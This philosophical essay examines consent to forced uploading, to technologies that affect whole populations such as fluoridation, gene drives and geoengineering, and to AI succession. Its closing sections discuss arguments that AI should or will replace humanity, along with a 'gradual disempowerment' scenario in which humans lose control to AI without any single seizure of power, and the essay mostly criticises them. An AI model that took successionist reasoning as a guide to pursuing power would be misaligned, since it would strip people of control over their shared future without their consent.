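Supporters of transhumanism can compare people who refuse it to the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Nobody has ever been able to avoid ageing and death, so people may have persuaded themselves that a life needs an end. It is reasonable to suspect this of views people formed when they had no alternative. But Clara has declined a real offer of uploading, which is at least some evidence that her preference does not depend on uploading being unavailable. If someone uploads her and destroys her body, the upload is in a position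 more like the fox's, because she cannot return and so has a strong motive to make peace with her new life.

### Choosing between selves with different values

Clara might reply that she cannot judge uploading until she has tried it. The philosopher L. A. Paul examined such decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as what an unfamiliar fruit tastes like. Some also change what people care about most, as having a child may do. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both.

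Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say that they love it and that you cannot understand what it is like while you are human. Their reports do not settle whether you should accept, because becoming vampires has changed the standards by which they judge. You cannot settle it by imagining the life, either. Paul concludes that you cannot make such a choice rationally in the usual way, by picturing each outcome and choosing the one you would prefer. You might still choose the experience to discover what it is like and who you would become.

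That may give a volunteer a reason to upload, but it doesn't justify uploading Clara by force, because she has decided that she doesn't want to make the discovery. If she cannot know what uploading would be like, neither can anyone else who hasn't been through it, and those who have are in the same position as the vampires.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposed a way to make such decisions. He treats a person's past, present and future selves like members of a group who disagree. Each self values the possible outcomes by its own standards. The person gives each self a weight, then chooses the outcome with the highest weighted average value. Future selves might deserve less weight if they share little with the present one, and past selves might keep some weight because of the sacrifices they made.

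The table applies a simplified version of this method to Clara. The figures are invented and leave out her past selves. Clara now values staying as she is at 8 and uploading at 2. If she stays, her later self will still value staying at 8, but if she is uploaded, her later self will value having been uploaded at 10.

| Weight on Clara now | Weight on her later self | Average for staying | Average for uploading | Verdict |
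|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 8 | 6 | Stay |
| 1/5 | 4/5 | 8 | 8.4 | Upload |

The verdict changes if the weight given to Clara's present self falls below a quarter, and the figures don't establish which weights are right. If each self were weighted by the number of years it lives, a woman of forty would have less than 4 per cent of the weight against an upload that expected to run for a thousand years. The approval of almost any upload that liked its life would then outweigh her objection. Comparing the figures also requires both selves to measure value on the same scale, which is as hard to establish for one person's changing selves as for two different people.

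The change can also affect the result. If an engineer made the upload twice as enthusiastic, so that it valued its life at 20, uploading would average 11 even with equal weights. Approval produced by the change would then count as if it were independent evidence.

Pettigrew's method is for people making decisions about their own lives. Clara may use it to give her future self a great deal of weight or very little, but it does not entitle anyone else to choose the weights for her.

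### What psychiatric patients think afterwards

There are no uploaded people to ask whether they approve of the change, but researchers have asked a similar question of psychiatric patients who were hospitalized against their will. Some psychiatrists expect these patients to be grateful later, which *Coercion in psychiatric care* calls the "Thank you" test. The article cites a review by Katsakou and colleagues in which between 33 and 81 per cent of patients later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial.

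*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, one of the larger studies, followed patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, 847 of the 1,353 people interviewed (62.6 per cent) approved of having been admitted, and the rest disapproved. Approval was lower among patients who had been given medication by force (57.7 per cent) than among the others (64.6 per cent), and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for other factors. The study did not assign forced medication at random, so it cannot show that the medication lowered approval.

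Researchers interviewed only two thirds of the original group. The true approval rate would be about 42 per cent if all of the roughly 675 others disapproved, and 75 per cent if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but people who resented their treatment may well have been less willing to talk to researchers about it. Also, 11 per cent of those interviewed were still in hospital, where it may be harder to criticise the decision that put them there.

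Other results vary widely. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized* cites an English study in which only 40 per cent of the patients interviewed after a year thought their admission had been justified. In a Japanese web survey, *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, 67.9 per cent of those whom a prefectural governor had ordered into hospital felt their admission had been necessary, but those who felt this numbered only 19.

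Later approval also doesn't always mean that someone has changed their mind. In the Norwegian study that cites the English figures, nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. In an American study it mentions, 52.6 per cent of involuntary patients said they needed to be there. To learn how often treatment changes people's minds, researchers have to follow those who objected at the start. The MacArthur Coercion Study did this, and according to *Coercion in psychiatric care*, roughly half of the patients who had first denied needing hospital later changed their view.

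A person can think their admission to hospital was right and still think they were wronged. In a study by Eriksson and Westrin, 51 per cent of committed patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person during their care, as did 38 per cent of those who had entered hospital voluntarily.

These figures only modestly support the prediction that people changed by force will approve. Many patients do come to approve, and for someone who has recovered from a psychosis this may be a considered judgment. But a large minority do not, even though doctors had usually concluded that these patients were seriously ill, which Clara is not. If unwilling uploads approved at the European rate, about 374,000 in every million would still object, and they might have no body to return to.

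Some patients' approval of psychiatric treatment is more credible because others condemn it. If a treatment made everyone approve of it, as assimilation by the Borg does, their approval would be no evidence of its value. Psychiatric treatment evidently leaves many people able to condemn it, so when others approve, their approval is some evidence of its value.

### The patient with the switch

A Dutch case, described by Leentjens and colleagues in 2004, shows how doctors can sometimes avoid relying on a changed person's opinion. A 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease had received deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send a current into part of the brain. With the stimulator on, he could move about quite well but was manic, and medication did not control the mania. With it off, he could think clearly but was too disabled to leave his bed. He could live in a psychiatric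 hospital with the stimulator on, or in a nursing home with it off.

His doctors judged that he could not make this decision while he was manic, so they switched the stimulator off before asking him. He chose to have it switched back on and to go to the psychiatric hospital.

If the doctors had asked him with the stimulator on, a "yes" might have been a symptom of the mania. They switched it off and got his answer while his capacity was intact, before switching it on again. He therefore consented in the ordinary sense, and the doctors did not have to rely on later approval. He was also better placed to choose than Paul's vampire candidate, because he had already lived in both conditions.

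The case is limited as evidence because it concerns one man, and both of his options were bad. Being unable to leave his bed may have put him under as much pressure as the mania did, though in a different direction. The doctors also could not have used this method if the stimulator had permanently changed his brain, as uploading would if it destroyed the brain.

### Restoring a capacity and installing a value

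A treatment that restores a patient's ability to decide leaves her free to approve or disapprove of it afterwards. Suppose a woman with a high fever refuses antibiotics because she thinks the nurses are poisoning her. After treatment she can recognise the nurses, remember what happened and judge it by the values she had before she fell ill. She might thank the doctors, or, if she is a Christian Scientist, she might condemn them.

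Doctors who use a treatment to install a value choose that value for the patient. If the doctors had given the Christian Scientist a drug that removed her faith, she would probably approve of the antibiotics, but her approval would only be an effect of the drug. Gerald Dworkin makes a related distinction in his essay, suggesting that people would most readily agree to paternalism that preserves or improves their ability to consider and carry out their own decisions.

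Once a patient's capacity has been restored, their next answer also has authority. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that if a person held back from Mill's damaged bridge later condemns the interference, it was still not wrong, provided nobody knew beforehand that the person would object, but any further interference would be. In *Star Trek: Voyager*, Janeway would not promise to give Seven of Nine's later answer that authority.

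Enhancement often improves a person's abilities and changes her values at the same time. A procedure that greatly improved Clara's memory and reasoning might enable her to understand arguments that she cannot follow now, but also make her bored by the friends and pleasures she cares about most. The greater the change, the harder it would be for anyone, including Clara, to tell whether she had understood something new or only acquired different tastes. Her approval afterward could then be no better evidence that the change was justified than if the procedure had directly installed the values that led her to approve.

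### When later approval is informative

Approval is better evidence if the person gives it by standards she held before the change. Clara might have refused because she expected to lose her sense of humour and her love for her sister. An upload that still has both and says her fears were mistaken answers her objection, but one that says neither matters any more confirms it. The simplest way to apply this test would be to record a person's reasons before the change and compare them with what she says later. The test would not help if Clara refused because she believed the upload would be only a copy, since the upload would remember being Clara whether or not she had survived.

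She should also be able to return to something like her earlier life. People who could leave and decide to stay have given stronger evidence than people who have no choice but to adapt. Den Otter suggests that people revived against their wishes could kill themselves, but suicide would not return them to such a life. A temporary change that ended automatically would be better still, because researchers could then ask the original person, who would remember both conditions. The Dutch doctors could do almost this. A temporary change would be impossible after a scan that destroyed the brain, unless someone could rebuild it.

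The approval should be independent of whoever made the change. An upload would run on a computer that somebody else controlled. If the same company had designed its motives, asked the questions and could switch it off, even a sincere "yes" would be weak evidence. Someone outside the company should conduct the interview, the upload should not be penalized for complaining, and the engineers should not have been able to adjust it until it gave the answer they wanted. The results should also account for every upload, including any that were deleted or altered. The European study shows how much can depend on people who never answer, and a company that deleted or altered its unhappy uploads could report that all the rest approved.

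Since these conditions concern evidence, meeting all of them would show only that the change had probably been good for the person, not that anyone had been entitled to make it. The conditions also suggest that useful evidence could come from volunteers who try reversible changes and report on them, which would not override anyone's refusal. Their reports might persuade Clara to reconsider. But volunteers wanted the change to begin with, so their satisfaction would be a much better guide to how other volunteers would feel than to how she would.

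## How whole populations can consent to a technology

Volunteers can try an enhancement without imposing it on anybody else, but some technologies cannot be limited to volunteers. A city cannot send fluoride through its pipes only to the households that want it, and no country could dim sunlight without affecting its neighbours. If such changes needed consent as surgery does, everyone they affected would have to agree.

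### The veto problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a single patient can overrule any number of expert doctors. This power is tolerable because the patient bears most of the risk of using it. Georgette Malette risked only her own life when she refused a blood transfusion, whereas a resident who vetoes a sea wall also leaves the neighbours' houses to flood.

Unanimity is also nearly impossible in a large group. Suppose that each resident of a town has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to the wall, independently of the others. The chance that all n residents agree is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for 1,000 people and 0.0045 per cent for 10,000. Real neighbours influence one another, so their answers are not independent, but one firm opponent could still stop the wall. Somebody who doesn't mind the wall could also threaten to block it unless the others pay.

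The people harmed by a veto have not consented to their situation either. No child agreed to be born where malaria is common, and an adult who blocks a way of ending it is deciding for those children too. Leaving people in a danger they already face may differ morally from exposing them to a new one, but it is hard to believe that this difference always favours doing nothing. So there is a good case for the fourth reply to the consent objection, that no one has a veto over how the world changes. That reply does not settle what people who refuse should have instead of a veto.

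### Engineering as a social experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed an answer in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. They compared engineering to an experiment on society, because engineers learn some of the effects of a new technology only after people start living with it. If the public are experimental subjects, they should be protected by informed consent, as medical subjects are.

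Martin and Schinzinger knew that engineers often cannot identify everyone a technology affects, so they set two conditions for consent in those cases. Someone must spread the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand. A group that represents many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to risk must then consent on their behalf. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) quotes and criticises these conditions.

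It is unclear whether everyone in this group has to agree. If so, any one member can still veto the technology, though fewer people have that power. If a majority is enough, van de Poel doubts that the result is still informed consent. The information needed for informed consent may also not exist, since van de Poel calls a technology experimental when there is too little experience of using it to assess its risks and benefits.

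Waiting for more experience creates another difficulty, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. This makes informed consent difficult, because people can most easily refuse a technology before they understand its effects.

Van de Poel therefore drops individual consent as a general requirement. He proposes 16 conditions for acceptable experiments with technology, four of which replace individual consent.

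- The people subject to the experiment are informed.
- Democratically legitimised bodies approve it.
- Its subjects can influence how it is set up, carried out, monitored, evaluated, changed and stopped.
- Its subjects can withdraw.

The second of these is a collective decision, which van de Poel recognises could let a majority sacrifice a few people for the common good. The rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it are meant to prevent that, as are three conditions about justice. Vulnerable people must be left out, specially protected or given a particular benefit. Hazards and benefits must be shared fairly, and harm must be reversible or, if that is impossible, compensated. Most of the other conditions limit the damage, for instance by requiring organisers to start small, watch for harm and remain able to stop.

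The right to withdraw is the condition closest to individual consent, but it is hard to apply to technologies that affect whole populations. A person who lives beside a new chemical plant can withdraw by moving house, but this may be a heavy burden. If withdrawing meant closing the plant instead, every neighbour would again have a veto. Van de Poel does not intend the conditions as a checklist, and he allows stronger moral reasons to override them.

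Van de Poel gives human enhancement as an example of a technology with unknown effects on society. A clinic selling memory implants could meet most of the conditions by starting with a few customers and publishing what happened to them. The builders of a superintelligence would find it much harder to promise that they could stop the experiment, or that anyone could withdraw.

### Peoples with a right to refuse

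Another approach gives a whole people the power to refuse. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) refers repeatedly to "free, prior and informed consent". The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples explains the terms in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). Consent is free if nobody intimidates or manipulates the community and it can choose its own representatives. It is prior if the community takes part from the design stage, before others have settled the important details. It is informed if people have accurate information in a language they understand, including whether the project could be reversed.

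An indigenous people gives this consent as a whole. According to the Expert Mechanism, individual members cannot hold or exercise the right, because it protects things they share, such as land and culture. A reindeer herder who disagrees with her community's "yes" therefore has no veto under these provisions. But her community could not consent to a brain scan on her behalf, because the Declaration separately gives every indigenous individual a right to physical and mental integrity.

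Whether a refusal binds the state depends on what the state wants to do. It may not relocate a people without their consent, and it must ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on their land unless they consent. For new laws that may affect them, and for projects such as mines, the state must consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent, but this wording does not settle what happens if they still refuse. The Expert Mechanism says consultation must let them influence the outcome, not just be heard, and it traces the idea to a people's right to accept or refuse proposals freely. A government could still claim that it had negotiated honestly and failed. The Declaration allows military activities without agreement if a relevant public interest justifies them.

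This reduces the veto problem, because a few communities have to agree instead of millions of individuals. The Expert Mechanism presents consent partly as a remedy for conquest and for the racial doctrines used to justify taking indigenous land, so not every group that dislikes a technology can claim the same right. The Amish, for example, are not an indigenous people in this sense. But the Declaration also protects indigenous peoples from forced assimilation, and the moral reason for that protection seems to cover any community whose way of life others planned to end.

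### Fluoride in the water

On 25 January 1945, Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay. This was an experiment in the ordinary sense as well as in Martin and Schinzinger's, because researchers compared the city's children with those in nearby Muskegon, which had not added fluoride. The city's elected commission had approved the plan, but nobody asked each resident for consent.

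Other cities have held referendums. Voters in Calgary, Canada, rejected fluoridation four times between 1957 and 1971 and approved it in 1989. The city began adding fluoride in 1991, and its council voted to stop in 2011. About 62 per cent of voters supported bringing it back in a 2021 vote, and the city resumed in 2025. The same year, Utah became the first American state to ban fluoridation, overruling towns that wanted it.

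Opponents of fluoridation have a stronger claim to individual consent than opponents of a traffic rule, because fluoride enters their bodies and is meant to improve their health, like a small dose of medicine they have refused. But they can avoid most of it by buying bottled water or a suitable filter, and a city could remove much of the unfairness by paying for the filters. Calgary's opponents also lost nothing permanently in 1989, since they could keep arguing and won in 2011, though that victory was temporary too.

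### Mosquitoes that cross boundaries

It can be hard to decide who should be asked to consent to a field trial of modified mosquitoes. In 2016 the public mosquito control board in the Florida Keys planned to let the company Oxitec release modified males in Key Haven, a small neighbourhood. The males, which do not bite, carried a gene that would kill their offspring before adulthood. In a non-binding referendum that November, about 58 per cent of voters across the county supported a trial, but about 65 per cent of those in Key Haven opposed it. The board moved the trial elsewhere in the Keys, and releases of a newer version began in 2021.

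Voters across the county would have benefited from a successful trial, and Key Haven's voters lived where it would have taken place, so both groups had some claim to decide. The board respected the neighbourhood's refusal, but a local veto may only move a project to a place where people have less power to stop it. The people at the new sites did not get their own referendum, and some of them objected too.

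Researchers who plan such trials distinguish individual consent from community authorisation. They seek individual consent from people whose blood they test or whose homes they enter to collect insects, because those people are research subjects in the usual sense. They ask community leaders or another representative body to authorise the release itself. This authorisation does not imply that every resident agreed, and calling it consent would obscure any refusals.

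The distinction works reasonably well while the insects stay near the village and soon die out. In July 2019, the research consortium Target Malaria released several thousand sterile male mosquitoes at Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, after the national regulator and the village had agreed. In August 2025, the government ordered the consortium to stop its work in the country. The males released in 2019 had left no descendants, so the state could still end the experiment.

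Target Malaria's long-term plan involves gene drives, which would be much harder to stop. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, in some designs to nearly 100%, so a modification can spread through a wild population from a small release. It could cross borders into places where people had not authorised it. One village's agreement would then be far from enough, but requiring every village in the region to agree would let any one of them leave the others with malaria by refusing.

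### A balloon over northern Sweden

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard project on solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. According to Kahn and Levien (2021), in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*, the researchers eventually wanted to release a small amount of particles high in the atmosphere. They planned a first balloon flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and Russia. The Swedish Space Corporation said in *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that this flight would test equipment such as steering and communications and release nothing.

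On 24 February 2021 the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the outside committee that Harvard had set up to advise on the project. Their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), asked the committee to cancel the flight. They complained that the project had made an agreement with the space corporation without, as they understood it, talking to the Saami or the Swedish government. Harvard had chosen the committee's members itself, almost all of them living in the United States, and none represented Sweden. The groups also argued that the equipment test could not be separated from its purpose of making a later release possible. They wrote that such technology must not advance without "full, global consensus on its acceptability".

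On 31 March the space corporation called off the flight. David Keith, one of the project's leaders, told Kahn and Levien that the researchers had consulted the Swedish government and Swedish scientists. They had also offered to talk to the Saami Council after it raised concerns, but the council had declined. Its vice president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, said people would see a dialogue as a negotiation, after which the tests could go ahead with a few adjustments. This is a problem for any procedure that treats consultation as a step towards consent. People who would refuse every version of a project have a reason to stay away, because organisers may count their attendance in the project's favour.

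Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* claims that the project violated the Saami right to free, prior and informed consent. The claim is strong on timing, since the researchers booked the flight before approaching the Saami, and consultation is supposed to begin at the design stage. It is less clear that the flight's effects on Saami land gave the Saami a right to forbid it. Larsson-Blind acknowledged that the first test carried limited risks, and said the Saami Council objected to testing solar geoengineering anywhere.

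The demand for global consensus goes well beyond the Declaration, which gives peoples a say over what affects them and their own territories. Taken literally, it would let any country or people block the research for everyone. In *Dimming the midnight sun?*, Oksanen describes indigenous peoples as among the most vulnerable both to climate change and to any environmental effects of geoengineering. Geoengineering might therefore harm some of these peoples, while a veto on it might harm others.

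The refusal also did not end the project at once. The Saami Council, in *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project*, reports that indigenous protests had already led to the cancellation of a test flight in the United States before the plan moved to Sweden. After the Swedish cancellation, the researchers considered moving it back to the United States. They had suspended work by August 2023, according to Shaw and Stock in *An Update on SCoPEx*. The lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, gave up the project in March 2024, saying in remarks published by Scientific American that it was time to pursue other research. The opposition stopped the 2021 flight, but how far it caused the project's end is uncertain.

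In its closing statement, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended robust engagement with local communities before any future flight. Engagement is a weaker requirement than consent, because organisers can consult a community and still go ahead with the flight if it refuses.

### What each procedure does for people who refuse

The procedures in these cases differ most when a minority refuses a change that nobody can undo.

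| Procedure | What a refusal can do | If the change is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Unanimity** | Stop the change for everyone | The refuser is safe, but people who needed the change go without it |
| **Majority vote** | Add one vote against | The minority loses for good, however much it had at stake |
| **Representative decision** | Put pressure on officials or help to remove them | Removing them afterwards comes too late |
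| **Compensation** | Raise the cost of going ahead | Money may not replace what the refuser has lost |
| **Opt-out** | Exempt the refuser | The refuser is safe only if a tolerable alternative survives |

A majority vote doesn't measure how much each side would gain or lose. Suppose that 900 of a town's 1,000 residents would each gain 10 points from a project and the other 100 would each lose 50. The project passes by 900 votes to 100. It would pass by the same margin if the minority lost 200 points each, although the town as a whole would then be worse off.

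A rule that winners must compensate losers treats these two projects differently. In the first, full compensation requires 5,000 points, or about 5.6 from each winner, which leaves every winner better off and nobody worse off. In the second, it requires 20,000 points, or about 22 from each winner, so the majority would drop the project. The rule does not require anyone's consent. It depends on an honest estimate of the losses, and it fails for people who would accept no sum, such as a community that expects to lose its religion or way of life.

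Payment means more when people can still refuse it. Under the UN Declaration, a people facing relocation must first consent and agree on fair compensation, with the option of return where possible. If the state may take the land first and pay afterwards, the people have a right to payment but can no longer refuse. The Declaration also provides for redress in such cases, but as a remedy for a wrong already done.

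Elected representatives can protect a minority better than a referendum can, because they can bargain, add exemptions and hear evidence about who will be hurt. They can also ignore a group too small to decide an election. Under either method, defeat in a democracy is acceptable largely because the losers may win next time, and an irreversible change takes that chance away. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority for such changes and to delay them while smaller, reversible trials are possible. Delay may also do permanent harm, since people may die of malaria while waiting for a gene drive.

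An opt-out is the best arrangement for people who refuse a technology, provided they can actually avoid it. Someone can avoid treated tap water by drinking bottled water, but nobody can opt out of a change to the stratosphere. Opting out of a change to the body usually places little burden on other people, so there is rarely a good reason to let a majority decide instead. If 99 per cent of a city voted to upload its residents, those voters could upload themselves without uploading everyone else.

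### Legitimacy instead of consent

Wright argues in *Clicking Through Consent* that citizens do not consent to whatever their government decides just because they vote. People may vote only to keep out a worse candidate, and different voters may have a policy, a person or a general mood in mind. Someone who votes against fluoridation and loses has clearly not agreed to drink fluoridated water. Wright would have courts and legislatures rely less on consent and more on people's basic interests. This avoids pretending that people have consented, but whoever defines those interests could use them to justify the paternalism that consent was supposed to prevent.

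Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* distinguishes three models of consent. One of these, explicit consent, requires people to actually agree. This is practically impossible for geoengineering because it would affect nearly everyone alive and people not yet born, and because those who refused could not opt out of some methods.

Implied consent is agreement inferred from what people have accepted elsewhere. The argument is that people who already live with a similarly risky technology have in effect accepted the one in question. Wong replies that nobody can measure the risks of geoengineering well enough to make the comparison, and that people may apply different values in different parts of life. Anyone who claimed to know the right measure could also make decisions for everybody else.

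Hypothetical consent is the easiest model to apply, but it faces the doubts already raised about uploading Clara. Wong adds that geoengineering would affect people's ideas of a good life and a good society. Reasonable people disagree about these, so it is hard to find conditions for the imagined choice that they would all accept as fair.

Wong does not choose between the models and thinks the choice depends on what kind of political order a person favours. Critics who call geoengineering undemocratic because people cannot decide on it directly assume participatory democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if those affected take part in making it. A supporter of representative democracy might be satisfied if people would accept the institutions that decide.

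This is a fair warning against concluding too quickly that a decision is illegitimate because people were not asked. But people who actually refused have still not agreed, so it seems clearer to ask whether something other than consent could justify the decision.

Wong writes that David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer argued in 2009 that geoengineering research should require informed consent, and in 2013 that it should require political legitimacy instead. On the later view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Such a decision can bind people who opposed it without anyone claiming that they consented.

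Legitimacy is probably the better standard for changes to the shared world, because it gives objectors a fair hearing and some protection without letting one of them decide for everybody. But if institutions must respect the moral right to refuse surgery, even a perfectly representative world parliament could not legitimately order anyone to be uploaded.

The standard is also hard to meet, because no existing institution fully represents everyone whom a gene drive or a planetary sunshade might affect, and future generations cannot vote. Calls for public agreement before anyone builds a superintelligence face the same difficulty, since one country's voters could not speak for the rest of the world. In the Swedish case, the Saami Council has a stronger argument about legitimacy than its demand for global consensus, because Harvard picked the committee that would advise on the balloon flight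 and included no one from Sweden.

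## AI successors and the handover of decisions to AI

People who want to upload Clara by force expect her to wake up in the computer. Since the 1980s, other writers have instead imagined machines that would replace human beings or govern them, perhaps without touching anyone's brain. Consent to surgery is a weaker guide to these futures, because there may be no particular act that anyone could refuse.

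### Mind children and worthy successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described both kinds of change in *Mind Children* (1988). In his account of uploading, a robot surgeon simulates the brain of an awake patient one thin layer at a time. The patient can press a button as often as he likes to switch control temporarily from the living tissue to the simulation. The surgeon removes the tissue only when the patient is satisfied that he feels no difference. The patient thus consents again at every layer, although someone who thinks an upload is only a copy would say that the button tests whether the copy is accurate, not whether the patient survives.

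Moravec described no way for humanity as a whole to consent to being succeeded by robots, or to refuse. He expected robots to inherit human culture and outgrow their makers, who would benefit from their work for a time and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about people. The comparison with parents fails on consent, because parents usually decide to have children, whereas here a few laboratories would decide for everyone.

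Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. One of its best-known advocates is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave roughly this argument.

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
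2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AIs, or to people enhanced by AI. His fourth premise, that the most intelligent gain power, is doubtful, since the most intelligent people today do not run the world. He is right that nobody can refuse on behalf of humanity, but by the same reasoning nobody can agree on its behalf. Sutton suggests that people could regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. He also accepted in the interview that change should be voluntary, but his argument gives people who object to succession no obvious way to opt out.

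Daniel Faggella, founder of the AI research firm Emerj, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer it to humanity as the ruler of the future. He thinks it would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers. He expects the present race between companies to produce something unworthy, so he supports international coordination. But he rejects the idea of humans staying in charge forever, which he calls an "eternal hominid kingdom".

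Faggella's caution would give objectors more time, and perhaps a chance to be heard. However, his definition depends on what "you" would prefer, and many people would never prefer a successor. He could answer that they would if they were wiser, which is hypothetical consent again, or that the successor's value outweighs their refusal. Successionism probably needs the second answer, which does not rely on consent at all.

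A successionist might also deny that replacement is extinction. Sauchelli notes that if only some AIs survived, this might not always count as our extinction, since that depends on who "we" are. This could matter a great deal to a volunteer who sees the AIs as a continuation of herself. It would not help Clara, because calling the survivors human would not mean she had agreed to be replaced by them.

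### Musk's "biological bootloader"

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system, then hands control to it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) includes some of the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, took him to mean that people are building a successor species.

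Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, read the post as more resigned than enthusiastic. She recalls that Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight the successionism of Google co-founder Larry Page, and thinks Musk now seems to have made peace with the possibility of succession. On another reading, people survive but are no longer in charge. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Musk recently repeated his view that people will become "like pet Labradors" beside a superintelligence, though he has also backed technology to link human brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage.

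Musk had used the same image in 2014, when he wrote that he hoped people were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. His attitude seems to have changed since then, as Teslo suggests. The success described in the later post could be achieved with no humans left alive, and the post gives no role to what people want. It does not predict that anyone will die, however, and a bootloader normally stays on the disk after it has run.

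### Whether predicting a future means wanting it

Defenders of these futures often answer that nobody is proposing to force anyone. Two LessWrong users argued about this in 2023, after one of them, a critic of uploading, wrote that some people seemed to want to force digital life on everyone else. The critic cited an AI researcher's remark about space probes slowed down by the need to "cradle bags of meat", and read it as contempt for biological humans. The critic thought most people did not want digital minds at all, and that a small group was planning the future as if this majority did not exist.

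The defender replied that there were three separate claims: uploading might be impossible, it might be bad for volunteers, and forcing it on people would be wrong. Hardly anybody disputed the third. A person can think that those who stay on Earth are missing a great experience on Mars without wanting to send them there by force. The defender also quoted a book about uploads by the economist Robin Hanson, who expected companies eventually to scan most humans *willing* to be scanned. The critic had heard a remark that "biology is over", which the defender said might have been a prediction and not a hope. The defender thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone and was working to prevent that.

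The defender was right about the writers the critic had cited, but went too far in saying that nobody believed in forced uploading. In 2000, Leitl had described a plan to forcibly upload the Amish. The critic then explained that forced uploading was only one case of a wider problem. People might also have to support digital minds they never wanted, or watch a minority claim the resources of space without consulting them. The critic suggested dividing the star systems among groups.

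The two were closer on these points than they sounded. The defender agreed that it would be unfair to give every digital mind an equal income if one person could make endless copies of himself and collect a share for each. The defender also had some sympathy for anyone who did not want to become unemployable and watch history go by at a thousand times human speed, and said a person could coherently argue for a permanent ban on those grounds. That objection is to a change in the shared world, so it still applies even if every upload is a volunteer.

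The distinction between predicting and wanting is sound, but it is less of a defence for people who are building what they predict. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls AI executives' warnings "politics masked as predictions". Ball told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the force that drives society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good.

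A belief in inevitability can also change what people want. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* describes such a change in Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work. In 2023 Barnett thought that a future out of human control would be very bad and had some ideas for preventing it, such as using AI to improve forecasting and cooperation. By 2025, as Kulveit reads him, he thought such a future was inevitable and good, and wanted to speed it up. Kulveit admits missing much of what Barnett wrote in between. But if the earlier ideas for prevention were any good, Barnett needed to show why they would no longer work before calling the outcome inevitable.

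### Losing control when nobody takes it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions. No AI seizes power, and no government orders anyone to do anything. The scenario shows that much of the consent objection applies even without force.

The argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, each organisation gains by replacing people, and those that delay fall behind. As organisations come to need people less, they have less reason to act on what people want. These effects also reinforce one another, because wealth from AI can buy political influence, which can lead governments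 to write laws that favour further automation.

A refusal can become nearly worthless without anyone overruling it. Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike puts at least 80 dollars at risk, so the government has to listen. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government gets 95 dollars from companies that run AI and 5 from wages. Workers still have the right to strike, but a strike threatens only 5 dollars. Underhill's refusal lost its force in a similar way when the humanoids took his customers.

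A critic could point out that governments already look after many people who do not work, including children and pensioners, and that votes do not depend on wages. Norway has remained a democracy with a large oil income, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and several oil states that began with weak institutions have treated their citizens much worse. The comparison suggests that people could keep control if they secured it before the change. This is a reason to act early, but it does not prove that they will lose control.

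It is hard to say who would have wronged them. Each company's customers and investors may have agreed, just as Anna and Ben each consented to an implant. Premise 2 of the original objection is true here, because the change reaches those who refuse it, but premise 3 is weaker than it was for surgery. Those who refuse have a claim to a tolerable way of life and a say in the rules, and gradual disempowerment threatens both.

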